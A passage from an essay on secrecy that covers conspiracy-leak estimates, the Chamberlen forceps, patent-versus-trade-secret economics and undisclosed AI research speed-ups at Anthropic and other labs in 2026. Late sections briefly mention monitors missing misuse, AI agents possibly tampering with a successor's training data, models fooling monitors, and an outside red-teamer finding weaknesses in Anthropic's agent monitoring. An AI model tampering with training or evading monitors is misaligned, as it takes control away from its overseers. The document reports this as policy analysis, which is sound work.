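| Bletchley Park | 10,000 | 30 | 70% | Over 99.9% |
| Soviet biological program, all staff | 65,000 | 16 | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| The same, if 5,000 knew its purpose | 5,000 | 16 | 28% | Over 99.9% |
| A small team | 100 | 30 | 1% | 52% |

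With Grimes's lowest estimate of *p*, Bletchley's secret had a 30 percent chance of lasting as long as it did, so its survival was unusual but not astonishing. With his highest estimate, the chance was about one in a trillion. His own method, assuming an even chance of exposure at thirty years, gives Bletchley a *p* of about 2.3 in a million, roughly half his lowest estimate. Bletchley's staff had signed the Official Secrets Act and believed in their work, while people who discovered misconduct at the FBI by chance had good reason to behave differently, so using a single *p* for both groups makes little sense.

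The odds in the Soviet rows depend heavily on who is counted. Nobody knows how many of the 65,000 understood that they were working on weapons, and depending on that number, sixteen years of secrecy was anywhere from nearly impossible to quite likely. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Ross, 2022) makes a related point about small groups, which the formula cannot rule out because it gives them good odds of keeping a secret for decades.

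Grimes also assumes that a single leak ends a secret. By that standard, Bletchley's secret ended during the war, when John Cairncross gave decrypts to the Soviet Union, although Germany never found out. Other leaks have no effect because nobody acts on them, as nearly happened with Gouzenko's in Ottawa.

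## Trade secrets and patents: what economists have measured

Grimes's formula gives a small group good odds of keeping a secret for decades. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons and physicians in London, kept their invention of the obstetric forceps secret for at least a century. The forceps are a pair of curved blades that fit around a baby's head so that an attendant can pull the child out during a difficult birth. According to tradition, two people carried the instrument into the house in a large gilded box, everyone else had to leave the room, and the Chamberlens blindfolded the mother. The earliest evidence of the forceps dates from about 1630. In 1733 Edmund Chapman, a surgeon, published what he had been able to discover of the family's method.

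The Chamberlens knew the value of the forceps they were keeping secret. Other practitioners often delivered a trapped child by fastening hooks in its head. A letter reproduced in Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery* describes how, in the early nineteenth century, the occupants of the family's old house in Essex found a hidden closet containing several forceps and a petition to the House of Commons. The petition lamented the deaths that ignorant midwives caused and hinted that the family would reveal its method for money. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen tried to sell the secret in Paris. To prove its worth, he tried to deliver a patient of François Mauriceau, a leading French obstetrician, but the woman, who was very small and had rickets, died of a ruptured womb. Chamberlen went home, translated Mauriceau's textbook, criticized the use of hooks in his preface, and made a fortune. Phillips,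 in *Men-Midwives of the past*, wrote that the family would never be forgiven for withholding knowledge that suffering women needed for personal gain.

Nobody can count the lives lost because of the secret. The death in Paris suggests that early forceps could be dangerous even when the family used them, though secrecy also kept other surgeons from improving them. The failed sales point to a general difficulty in selling a secret method, which is that buyers cannot judge it until they have seen it, and then they have little reason to pay.

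### The bargain of a patent

Patents are meant to solve this problem. The inventor publishes how the invention works, and in return the state forbids everyone else to use it without the inventor's permission for a fixed time, now usually 20 years from the application. After that, anyone may use it.

A trade secret needs no application and has no expiry date. The law protects information that has commercial value and is not generally known, provided its owner takes steps to guard it. It punishes theft and breach of confidence, but it does not stop a competitor from buying the product and taking it apart, or from making the same discovery independently, as outsiders did with GCHQ's and IBM's secret cryptography.

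Secrecy suits a process that leaves no trace in the finished product. It also suits a product that may be obsolete before the patent office finishes examining the application. A firm has less reason to patent if courts award small damages, or if it could not tell whether a rival was using the method.

Moser (2007), in *Why Don't Inventors Patent?*, expresses the choice as a formula. Let π be the yearly profit from an invention, θp the share of it that the inventor keeps with a patent, and θs the share the inventor keeps by secrecy. Let *C* be the cost of the patent, and *D* the present value of one dollar a year over the patent's life. The inventor should patent when

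(θp − θs) × π × D ≥ C

In 1851 both British and American patents lasted 14 years. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, *D* is about 7.7. In 2000 dollars, a British patent cost up to $37,000 and an American one $618. If a patent let the inventor keep a tenth more of the profit than secrecy would, a British inventor paying the full amount would need a profit of about $48,000 a year to justify it, and an American only about $800. But if secrecy protects the invention as well as a patent does, θp − θs is zero and a patent isn't worth any fee.

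The formula leaves out the profits a secret can earn after a patent would have expired. Moser thinks these are usually small. If profits stayed level and were discounted at the same rate, they would raise the value of even a permanent secret by only 30 percent. But profits are not always level. John Pemberton first sold Coca-Cola in 1886 without patenting it. A patent would have expired in 1903, and the number of plants bottling the drink grew from 2 in 1899 to more than 1,000 in 1920.

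### What inventors showed at the world's fairs

Patent records list only patented inventions, so they cannot show how many inventors chose secrecy. Moser used the catalogs of nineteenth-century world's fairs, which include both patented and unpatented inventions. Local committees chose exhibits for "novelty and usefulness", whether or not the exhibitor had a patent. Her data cover 7,219 exhibits, including every British and American exhibit at the Crystal Palace in London in 1851. British exhibitors stated their patents in the catalog, and she identified American patents by matching exhibitors' names and inventions with patent records.

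| Industry | British exhibits with patents, 1851 | American exhibits with patents, 1851 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing machinery | 30% | 44% |
| Engines | 25% | 42% |
| Agricultural machinery | 20% | 37% |
| Food processing | 8% | 7% |
| Textiles | 7% | 6% |
| Chemicals | 5% | 0% |
| All industries | 11% | 15% |

As the formula predicts, cheap American patents were associated with more patenting of machines but made almost no difference to patenting in industries where secrecy worked. Anyone who bought a machine could study it. In 1850, Isaac Singer took 11 days to work out how a rival's sewing machine operated. By contrast, chemists of the time could not analyze a dye well enough to copy it.

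The true rate of patenting may have been even lower, because some inventors with secrets must have stayed away from the fairs. Others exhibited without revealing their secrets. A Danish firm displayed paper glazed by its new machine but did not show the machine.

Moser then asked what happens when secrets become harder to keep. Chemical analysis improved greatly in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev published the periodic table, which let chemists predict the properties of substances. At the 1851 fair, none of the 32 American chemical exhibits had a patent. The patented share was 2 percent in 1876, 16 percent in 1893 and 18 percent in 1915.

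The trend fits her explanation, but the counts are small. The 1893 figure represents about ten exhibits, and she did not collect data on the other industries at the later fairs for comparison. The periodic table itself probably mattered less than the general progress of chemistry, since two German chemists synthesized a key component of the red dye madder in the same year that Mendeleev published the table. Companies' share of American chemical exhibits also rose from 15 percent in 1851 to 85 percent in 1915, and companies may have had their own reasons to patent more than individuals did.

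Secrecy also affects which inventions people pursue. *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, a study of nineteenth-century world's fairs, found no evidence that countries with patent laws invented more. But inventors in countries without them concentrated on fields where secrecy worked well, such as food processing and scientific instruments. Secrecy may also keep knowledge in one place. *Do Patents Weaken the Localization of Innovations?* (Moser 2011) found that American chemical invention became less geographically concentrated after chemists began to patent.

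### Asking the laboratories

In 1994, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh sent a questionnaire to 3,240 research laboratories belonging to American manufacturers, and 1,478 replied (*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, 2000). Managers estimated the percentage of their recent innovations for which each kind of protection had been effective. The table gives the averages, which add up to more than 100 because firms often use several kinds of protection for the same innovation.

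| Protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the market first | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Manufacturing strength | 46% | 43% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Secrecy's advantage over other kinds of protection was largest for processes, which competitors cannot buy and inspect. Patents worked best in medical equipment and drugs, where managers thought patents had protected at least half of new products.

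The survey also asked about the last invention each laboratory had decided not to patent. About 65 percent of respondents said that competitors could easily and legally have designed around a patent, 55 percent doubted that they could show the invention was new, and 47 percent objected to how much the application would disclose. A chemical company executive asked whether a patent would "teach our competitors and give the shop away."

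Secrecy had ranked much lower in a 1983 survey by Yale economists. Cohen and colleagues compared the large firms in 33 industries that both surveys covered. Secrecy was among the top two protections for new products in none of these industries in 1983 but in 24 in 1994. The two surveys used different scales and somewhat different lists of protections, so the size of the change is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues did not know what caused the change. In surveys by the US Census Bureau between 2008 and 2015, most firms also called trade secrecy their most important protection.

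These figures are managers' opinions about how many innovations were protected, not how valuable they were. A firm that protects only a tenth of its innovations by secrecy may be hiding the tenth that earns most of its profit. Firms also patent for reasons that have little to do with protecting a particular invention. About 82 percent of respondents said they had patented a product partly to block rivals from patenting something related, and 59 percent wanted to avoid lawsuits. In the 1940s DuPont patented more than 200 substitutes for nylon to protect the original. A firm can therefore hold many patents and still keep a lot secret.

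### Little patents and big secrets

The survey did not show which inventions firms hide. In *Little patents and big secrets*, Anton and Yao (2004) use a mathematical model, not data, to argue that where patents are weak, firms will patent small advances and hide large ones. In the model, two firms make the same product, and one has privately found a cheaper way to make it. That firm decides whether to patent its method and how much to reveal. Its rival then either copies what the first firm revealed and risks paying damages, or keeps using the old method.

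A firm that finds a cheaper way to make a product has some reason to reveal the advance, because a rival that knows it faces a lower-cost producer will make less, leaving more of the market to the inventor. But a detailed disclosure also teaches the rival how to cut its own costs.

A simplified version of the model shows how the two effects compare. Suppose the price is 100 minus the total number of units the firms make, the old method costs 40 a unit, and a copier expects to lose a fifth of its revenue in damages. One invention cuts the unit cost to 36, and another cuts it to 10.

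| Profit | Small invention (cost 36) | Large invention (cost 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival, if it copies the patented method | 216 | 737 |
| Rival, if it keeps the old method | 348 | 100 |
| Inventor, after patenting and disclosing everything | 514 | 1,140 |
| Inventor, if it says nothing and the rival suspects nothing | 484 | 1,225 |

The rival does not copy the small invention because damages would cost it more than copying would save. The inventor can therefore patent safely, and gains 30 from letting the rival know that the inventor's costs have fallen. The rival would copy the large invention if it were patented, and damages of a fifth of the rival's revenue would be poor compensation. Secrecy pays better, and would bring the inventor 1,600 if the rival guessed how low the inventor's costs were and cut production. For inventions of intermediate size, Anton and Yao find that a firm may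 patent part of the method, hide the rest, and treat the damages it collects as a kind of license fee.

The result depends on how strong patents are. If a copier expected to lose half its revenue, a patent on the large invention would earn 1,584, well above what secrecy earns against an unsuspecting rival.

The fairs provide rough evidence against the theory. In 1851, about 16 percent of the British exhibits that won awards had patents, compared with 11 percent of all British exhibits. Among manufacturing machines, 47 percent of award winners had patents, compared with 30 percent of all exhibits. But juries judged what they could see, while the theory is about hidden ways of making things cheaply, and even a method that saved a factory a lot of money might never have been exhibited. The theory is hard to test on the inventions it mainly concerns, because a firm that behaves as it predicts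 will not report them.

### When the government made inventors keep quiet

On 1 July 1940 Congress authorized the US Patent Office to order applicants to keep their inventions secret. Examiners passed on applications that touched on defense to reviewers from four agencies, and a recommendation from any one agency was enough for an order. The Patent Office then stopped examining the application and notified the inventor by standard letter. The inventor could not appeal, and after 1941 faced up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, or one for roughly every 25 applications. Radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber were among the fields most affected. On 30 November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the orders at once, leaving fewer than 800 in force, mostly on nuclear energy.

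Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the end of the secrecy orders in 1945 to measure how secrecy affected later invention. He could not simply compare secret patents with open ones, because reviewers had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy. Instead, he relied on differences in how long inventions were kept secret. An inventor who received an order in 1940 might have had to keep quiet for five years, and one who applied in 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with open ones from the same technical class and year, then checked whether the difference changed with the length of secrecy. He measured later invention by citations, the references in new patents to earlier ones they resemble.

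Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive at least one citation than those filed in 1940, relative to open patents of the same age. They received about 1.65 times as many citations. No effect appeared among government contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

Long periods of secrecy mainly reduced citations from patents filed three or four years after the original, and the gap then faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing, but that inventors later picked up the ideas. The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so his data omit earlier citations. He got similar results when he instead traced new technical words from patent titles into later titles.

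To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched DuPont's catalogs for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogs. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. The catalogs cover only one company, and other firms may have sold substitutes in the meantime.

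Firms that had received secrecy orders on a large share of their applications were also more likely to stop patenting in the fields concerned, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was concentrated among small firms and those without government contracts. These firms may have stopped inventing in those fields, or they may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross leans toward the first explanation because he would expect a switch to trade secrecy to be more common among large firms.

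The orders seem to have kept the information hidden. New words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in books and other patents in 1945, as the government was lifting the orders. Military classification and censorship ended or relaxed at about the same time, so the orders were probably not the only thing that had kept the information hidden.

The wartime rules were harsher than ordinary trade secrecy. A firm that keeps a process secret can still sell what it makes, but many inventors under the wartime rules had no patent and could not sell anything. Gross's findings on lost sales and abandoned fields are therefore weak evidence about voluntary secrets. His finding on later inventions applies more directly, because inventors cannot build on work they have not seen, whether a firm or the government hid it. Secrecy orders are now rare. The Patent Office issued 1,171 between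 2005 and 2015, about one for every 5,000 applications.

### Workers who leave

Employees can take a firm's secrets to a competitor without taking any documents. In 1820 Thomas Hancock, an English rubber manufacturer, invented a machine that recycled scraps, and he made all his workers swear to keep it secret. The secret came out in 1832, and competitors copied the machine almost immediately.

Modern firms use nondisclosure agreements, which forbid workers to reveal what they know, and noncompete clauses, which forbid them to join a rival for a time. Cohen and colleagues had no data on how the use of such contracts had changed, so they could not say whether tighter contracts explained the growing importance of secrecy. They did cite a study by the economist Josh Lerner, who found that trade secret disputes made up 43 percent of intellectual property lawsuits in a sample of 530 firms.

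Economists disagree about how far the law should help employers stop researchers from taking knowledge to competitors. A firm that expects to lose a new process this way may decide not to develop it. But researchers who change jobs also spread knowledge that others can build on, and Gross's results suggest that blocking this does harm. Large established firms may gain from tight restrictions even when the public loses, because their rivals learn less. Gross also found that the wartime orders he studied affected large firms less than small ones. His evidence concerns patent applications, so it cannot show what would happen if courts enforced employment contracts more strictly.

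### How long firms keep their secrets

Edwin Mansfield's 1985 study of 100 American firms is the best-known attempt to measure how quickly industrial secrets leak. He found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how it worked within about a year.

Imitation could take longer. In an earlier study of 48 innovations, which Anton and Yao cite, Mansfield and two colleagues found that competitors imitated 60 percent of the successful patented ones within four years. The other 40 percent went longer without being imitated, even though their patents described them in public. A firm can keep its lead for some time after losing a secret, because a rival still has to design its own version, build a factory and find customers. This may be why the managers in the 1994 survey rated secrecy so highly, even though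 Mansfield's figures suggest that it seldom lasts.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how fast knowledge spreads. The most common delay before one firm cited another's work was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. These delays are longer than Mansfield's partly because a citation appears only after the second firm has used the idea and written up the result.

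The famous secrets lasted far longer than any of these averages. The Chamberlens kept theirs for a century, and Coca-Cola's recipe has lasted 140 years, though several purported versions are in print. Such cases are weak evidence of how long secrets usually last, because people remember them for having lasted. The recipe's commercial importance is also hard to separate from the brand's, since a competitor with the exact formula still could not use the name.

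Mansfield's averages are four decades old and come from firms' own reports. They also combine products that anyone could buy and dismantle with processes hidden inside a plant, which probably stay secret longer. The data from the fairs and the laboratory surveys show how often inventors used secrecy, but not how long their secrets lasted, and nearly all the wartime orders ended on a date the government chose. Measuring how long trade secrets normally last would require firms to list their current ones, and the firms with the most valuable secrets have the least reason to take part.

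## Undisclosed speed-ups in AI research as of late 2026

In 2026, Anthropic invited METR, an outside organization, to study some of its current secrets and measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information from whatever METR published. METR's assessment is the best public evidence about hidden progress at an AI company, though readers can see only part of what it is based on.

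### What the companies keep back

The leading developers withhold their strongest models, the methods they use to build them, and most of their measurements of how much AI speeds up their research. They mainly keep the details secret, since the existence of the internal models is well known. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models for the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies mostly want to keep their methods from rivals, but legislators, customers and academic researchers usually learn no more than the rivals do.

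AI developers keep an advantage over outsiders even after they release a model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as the public can, and so get much more out of the same model.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased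 models itself this time, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR had scores for models that Anthropic never released, and could date them by when most employees gained access. It found that the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

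Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in a document Anthropic had published earlier with one of its smaller models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model in the spring and had otherwise improved at the usual rate.

METR gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about the distribution of question difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these fitted the data about equally well.

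When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been unusually low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. But Anthropic may also tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, in which case it is fairer to compare Anthropic's models with one another.

METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. They would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thinks it is unclear how well the result applies to more complicated real-world work.

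### How much of it is due to AI

A company can also progress faster by buying more computing power or hiring more people. METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation. It thought that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI has sped up research by a factor of about 1.8.

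The 80 percent figure is a guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas because AI did the setup. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal emoji polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, shows that this figure could be right even if the company is progressing only twice as fast.

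1. Overall progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, progress can double only if methods improve three times as fast. If methods used to supply two-thirds of the progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up by using a range of 2 to 3.
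2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so that multiplying labor by four only doubles the rate at which researchers find better methods. Speeding up methods by a factor of 2 to 3 therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labor.
3. The easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster, so the labor needed to keep up the new pace keeps growing. That brings her estimate to roughly 10.

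The answer depends most on the second step. If labor mattered twice as much as computing power, the same range would require only about 3 to 5 times as much labor. The match with the staff's 12 may therefore be partly luck, especially since people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. But the calculation shows that a large gain for individual researchers can produce a much smaller one for the company.

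METR found nothing that would obviously stop the pace from increasing further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described early signs of such contributions.

### The redactions

METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of its strongest evidence. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a conclusion depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

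Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions on X. He agreed that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the company had commercial reasons to protect the details and that competitors could use them to speed up. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

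METR had no obvious motive to exaggerate. It is funded by donations, and several of its staff had expected much less acceleration. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and the team did not agree on all of it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

### What Anthropic told the public and investors

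In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that they would automate AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that part in May and found that the evidence did not support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, although METR accepted the conclusion on other grounds. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

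In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In a private version that METR read, the company put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

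Anthropic's public statement was probably true, but it did not tell readers how close the company thought it was. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's verdict that Anthropic's Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

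Under Anthropic's safety policy, the doubling threshold is met if the company observes or expects the faster pace and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, while preparing to go public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that the company had already met the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found that Anthropic had written the day before that its newest released model was itself unlikely to meet the threshold, though this was uncertain. He thinks both statements can be true because the first concerns the company's whole research effort and the second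 a single model.

### Google's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to increased computing power and organizational investment.

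Weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements may describe the same facts. If improvements are getting harder to find, a laboratory could need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace, and its index would show no acceleration. Kavukcuoglu may also have been speaking loosely, or about newer models. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so outsiders must rely on Google's own account of both statements.

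### How outsiders find out

Developers sometimes publish work by unreleased models. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers, dated 4 December, in which another internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces.

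Anyone with the right training can check a proof without seeing the model that found it. OpenAI can therefore demonstrate what an internal model can do while keeping the model and its methods secret. But readers can't tell from a proof how much computing power the model used, how often it had failed, or how much it helps with AI research.

The time between a model's first use and its release is sometimes public. Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organizations because of its ability to hack. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff had used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development and reported that it made them four times as productive on average.

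Axios reported on 25 November 2026, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Such reports are good evidence of what some people in a company believe, but much weaker evidence of how fast its research is going.

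Companies tell investors things they might not volunteer to anyone else, because American law lets shareholders sue over false statements in a prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company selling shares also has a reason to make its progress sound impressive, so the filing and the cautious August report may each be biased in whichever direction suited the company.

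California's SB 53, a 2025 law, bars developers from punishing staff who work on safety risks for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the law. It does not protect staff who talk to reporters. A speed-up in research is not in itself a violation, so someone who revealed only that might have no protection.

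### What the secrecy has gained and cost

Outsiders cannot measure the lead Anthropic has gained because the company redacted the evidence that would show it. The redactions suggest that Anthropic believes competitors could use what METR saw. If so, the redactions protect its lead, but part of that lead would exist without secrecy because competitors would still need the computing power and staff to use the same methods.

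The secrecy led well-informed people to underestimate the speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Legislators have been debating how fast AI companies should go while the best evidence of their current pace is private.

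METR dates the faster pace of AI research from October 2025 and published its measurement thirteen months later. By then Anthropic had admitted to some acceleration, but it kept its August estimate private for about three months. The company, which had invited METR in, then allowed the estimate to be published. The methods and most of the supporting evidence remain secret.

### Why developers hold models back

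*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty gave a clear view on what companies would do with models able to help substantially with AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

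Competitive advantage was the most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in twelve interviews. Ten participants cited the shortage of computing power, since serving customers leaves a company less for its own research. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries. Six mentioned security, including the risk that others would copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Reasons for doubting secrecy included companies' need for revenue, raised by ten participants, and government intervention, which seven expected.

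These were expectations, and the sample was not representative. The interviewers invited 182 people, partly by looking for people who had written about AI improving itself.

Developers also cite safety as a reason for withholding models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Some people argue that the best internal models are already too powerful ever to release, or will be within months. They worry that a determined user could eventually get such a model to help with a biological weapon, and that the systems monitoring its reasoning would not catch it.

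The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks this argument supports the opposite policy. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained model to help develop a stronger one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would also require the model to be available to the public for at least 90 days first. He argues that safeguards too weak for ordinary users are far too weak for a model that is building its successor. A monitor that misses a user's weapons project could also miss AI agents tampering with the next model's training data.

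Patel expects the gap between internal and released models to grow if nothing changes. When progress becomes twice as fast, a six-month-old model is as far behind as a year-old model used to be. Releasing a model also takes work that does not help a company's research, such as building safeguards, dealing with lawyers and training the model for customers' tasks. He thinks companies may also fear a public backlash if every release threatens more jobs.

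Patel's argument is strong where the danger comes from the model itself, since an untrustworthy model can do more harm in a company's own data center than in a customer's browser. It is weaker on misuse, because a stranger who wants a biological weapon needs access to a model, and a company that keeps its model internal can limit access to researchers it has chosen. Patel would let companies take time to build safeguards before release, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

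He also suggests that public models could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that rivals could not use them to catch up. Rivals could still train their own models on the public models' answers to other questions, and several of the interviewed researchers gave such copying as a reason for secrecy.

### Proposals for telling outsiders more

A company could also keep a model internal but disclose more about how it uses the model. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to describe how they have used a model, including to build other models. Neither specifies in detail what developers should report about internal use. Charnock and colleagues suggest four kinds of information that developers could report.

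| Subject | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few tests relevant to AI research, and the share of internal computing that goes to these models |
| Use | How long the models work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors the models, and whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors |
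| Governance | Which uses it forbids, and roughly how many employees have access |

Developers have reasonable objections to disclosing some of this. A rival that saw a company move its computing power to internal models might hurry to do the same, and details of the monitoring could help someone evade it. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries, sometimes after a delay, and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside groups. They would also have the test scores updated at least every 90 days. Outside access can also improve safety directly. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

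This is close to the arrangement METR had at Anthropic, except that Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily and decided what the public could read. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz agrees. Legislators could then read the redacted evidence, though the company would have to trust them to keep it from its competitors.

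## Where the historical cases mislead about AI

Legislators who obtained Anthropic's redacted evidence would still have to judge how much the secret was worth and how long it could last. Many people in Washington would look to the atomic bomb for an answer. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) cites both in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and thinks nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course.

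Some differences between AI and the historical cases, such as the bomb, suggest that an AI company will lose its secrets faster than those cases imply, while others suggest that it will keep them longer.

### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) objected to comparisons with the Manhattan Project long before the argument about AI. By then, people had called for a new Manhattan Project for cancer, solar power and even nutritional supplements. He pointed out that nobody could have called for the original in this way, because its security officers would have silenced anyone who drew attention to it.

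He argued that anyone who wants to copy the Manhattan Project should consider what its secrecy hid. Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that the bomb would cost about $400 million, and it cost $2 billion. The project began as protection against a German bomb and ended with attacks on Japan, and officials let fewer than a dozen people discuss wartime policy. The United States ended the war without a coherent policy on atomic energy.

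Those reasons not to copy the project hold whether or not AI resembles a bomb. Gibbons is more concerned with the resemblance, and accepts it on one point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, just as the heads of a few AI companies can decide alone to release models that other people might use to do great harm. But she quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful model to the public. She also thinks a race would deny the government the time it needs to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

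Other critics object more broadly to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the comparison fails because AI is a general-purpose technology. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* warns that equating the two dangers encourages the all-or-nothing thinking of the nuclear arms race.

### A secret its owner cannot measure

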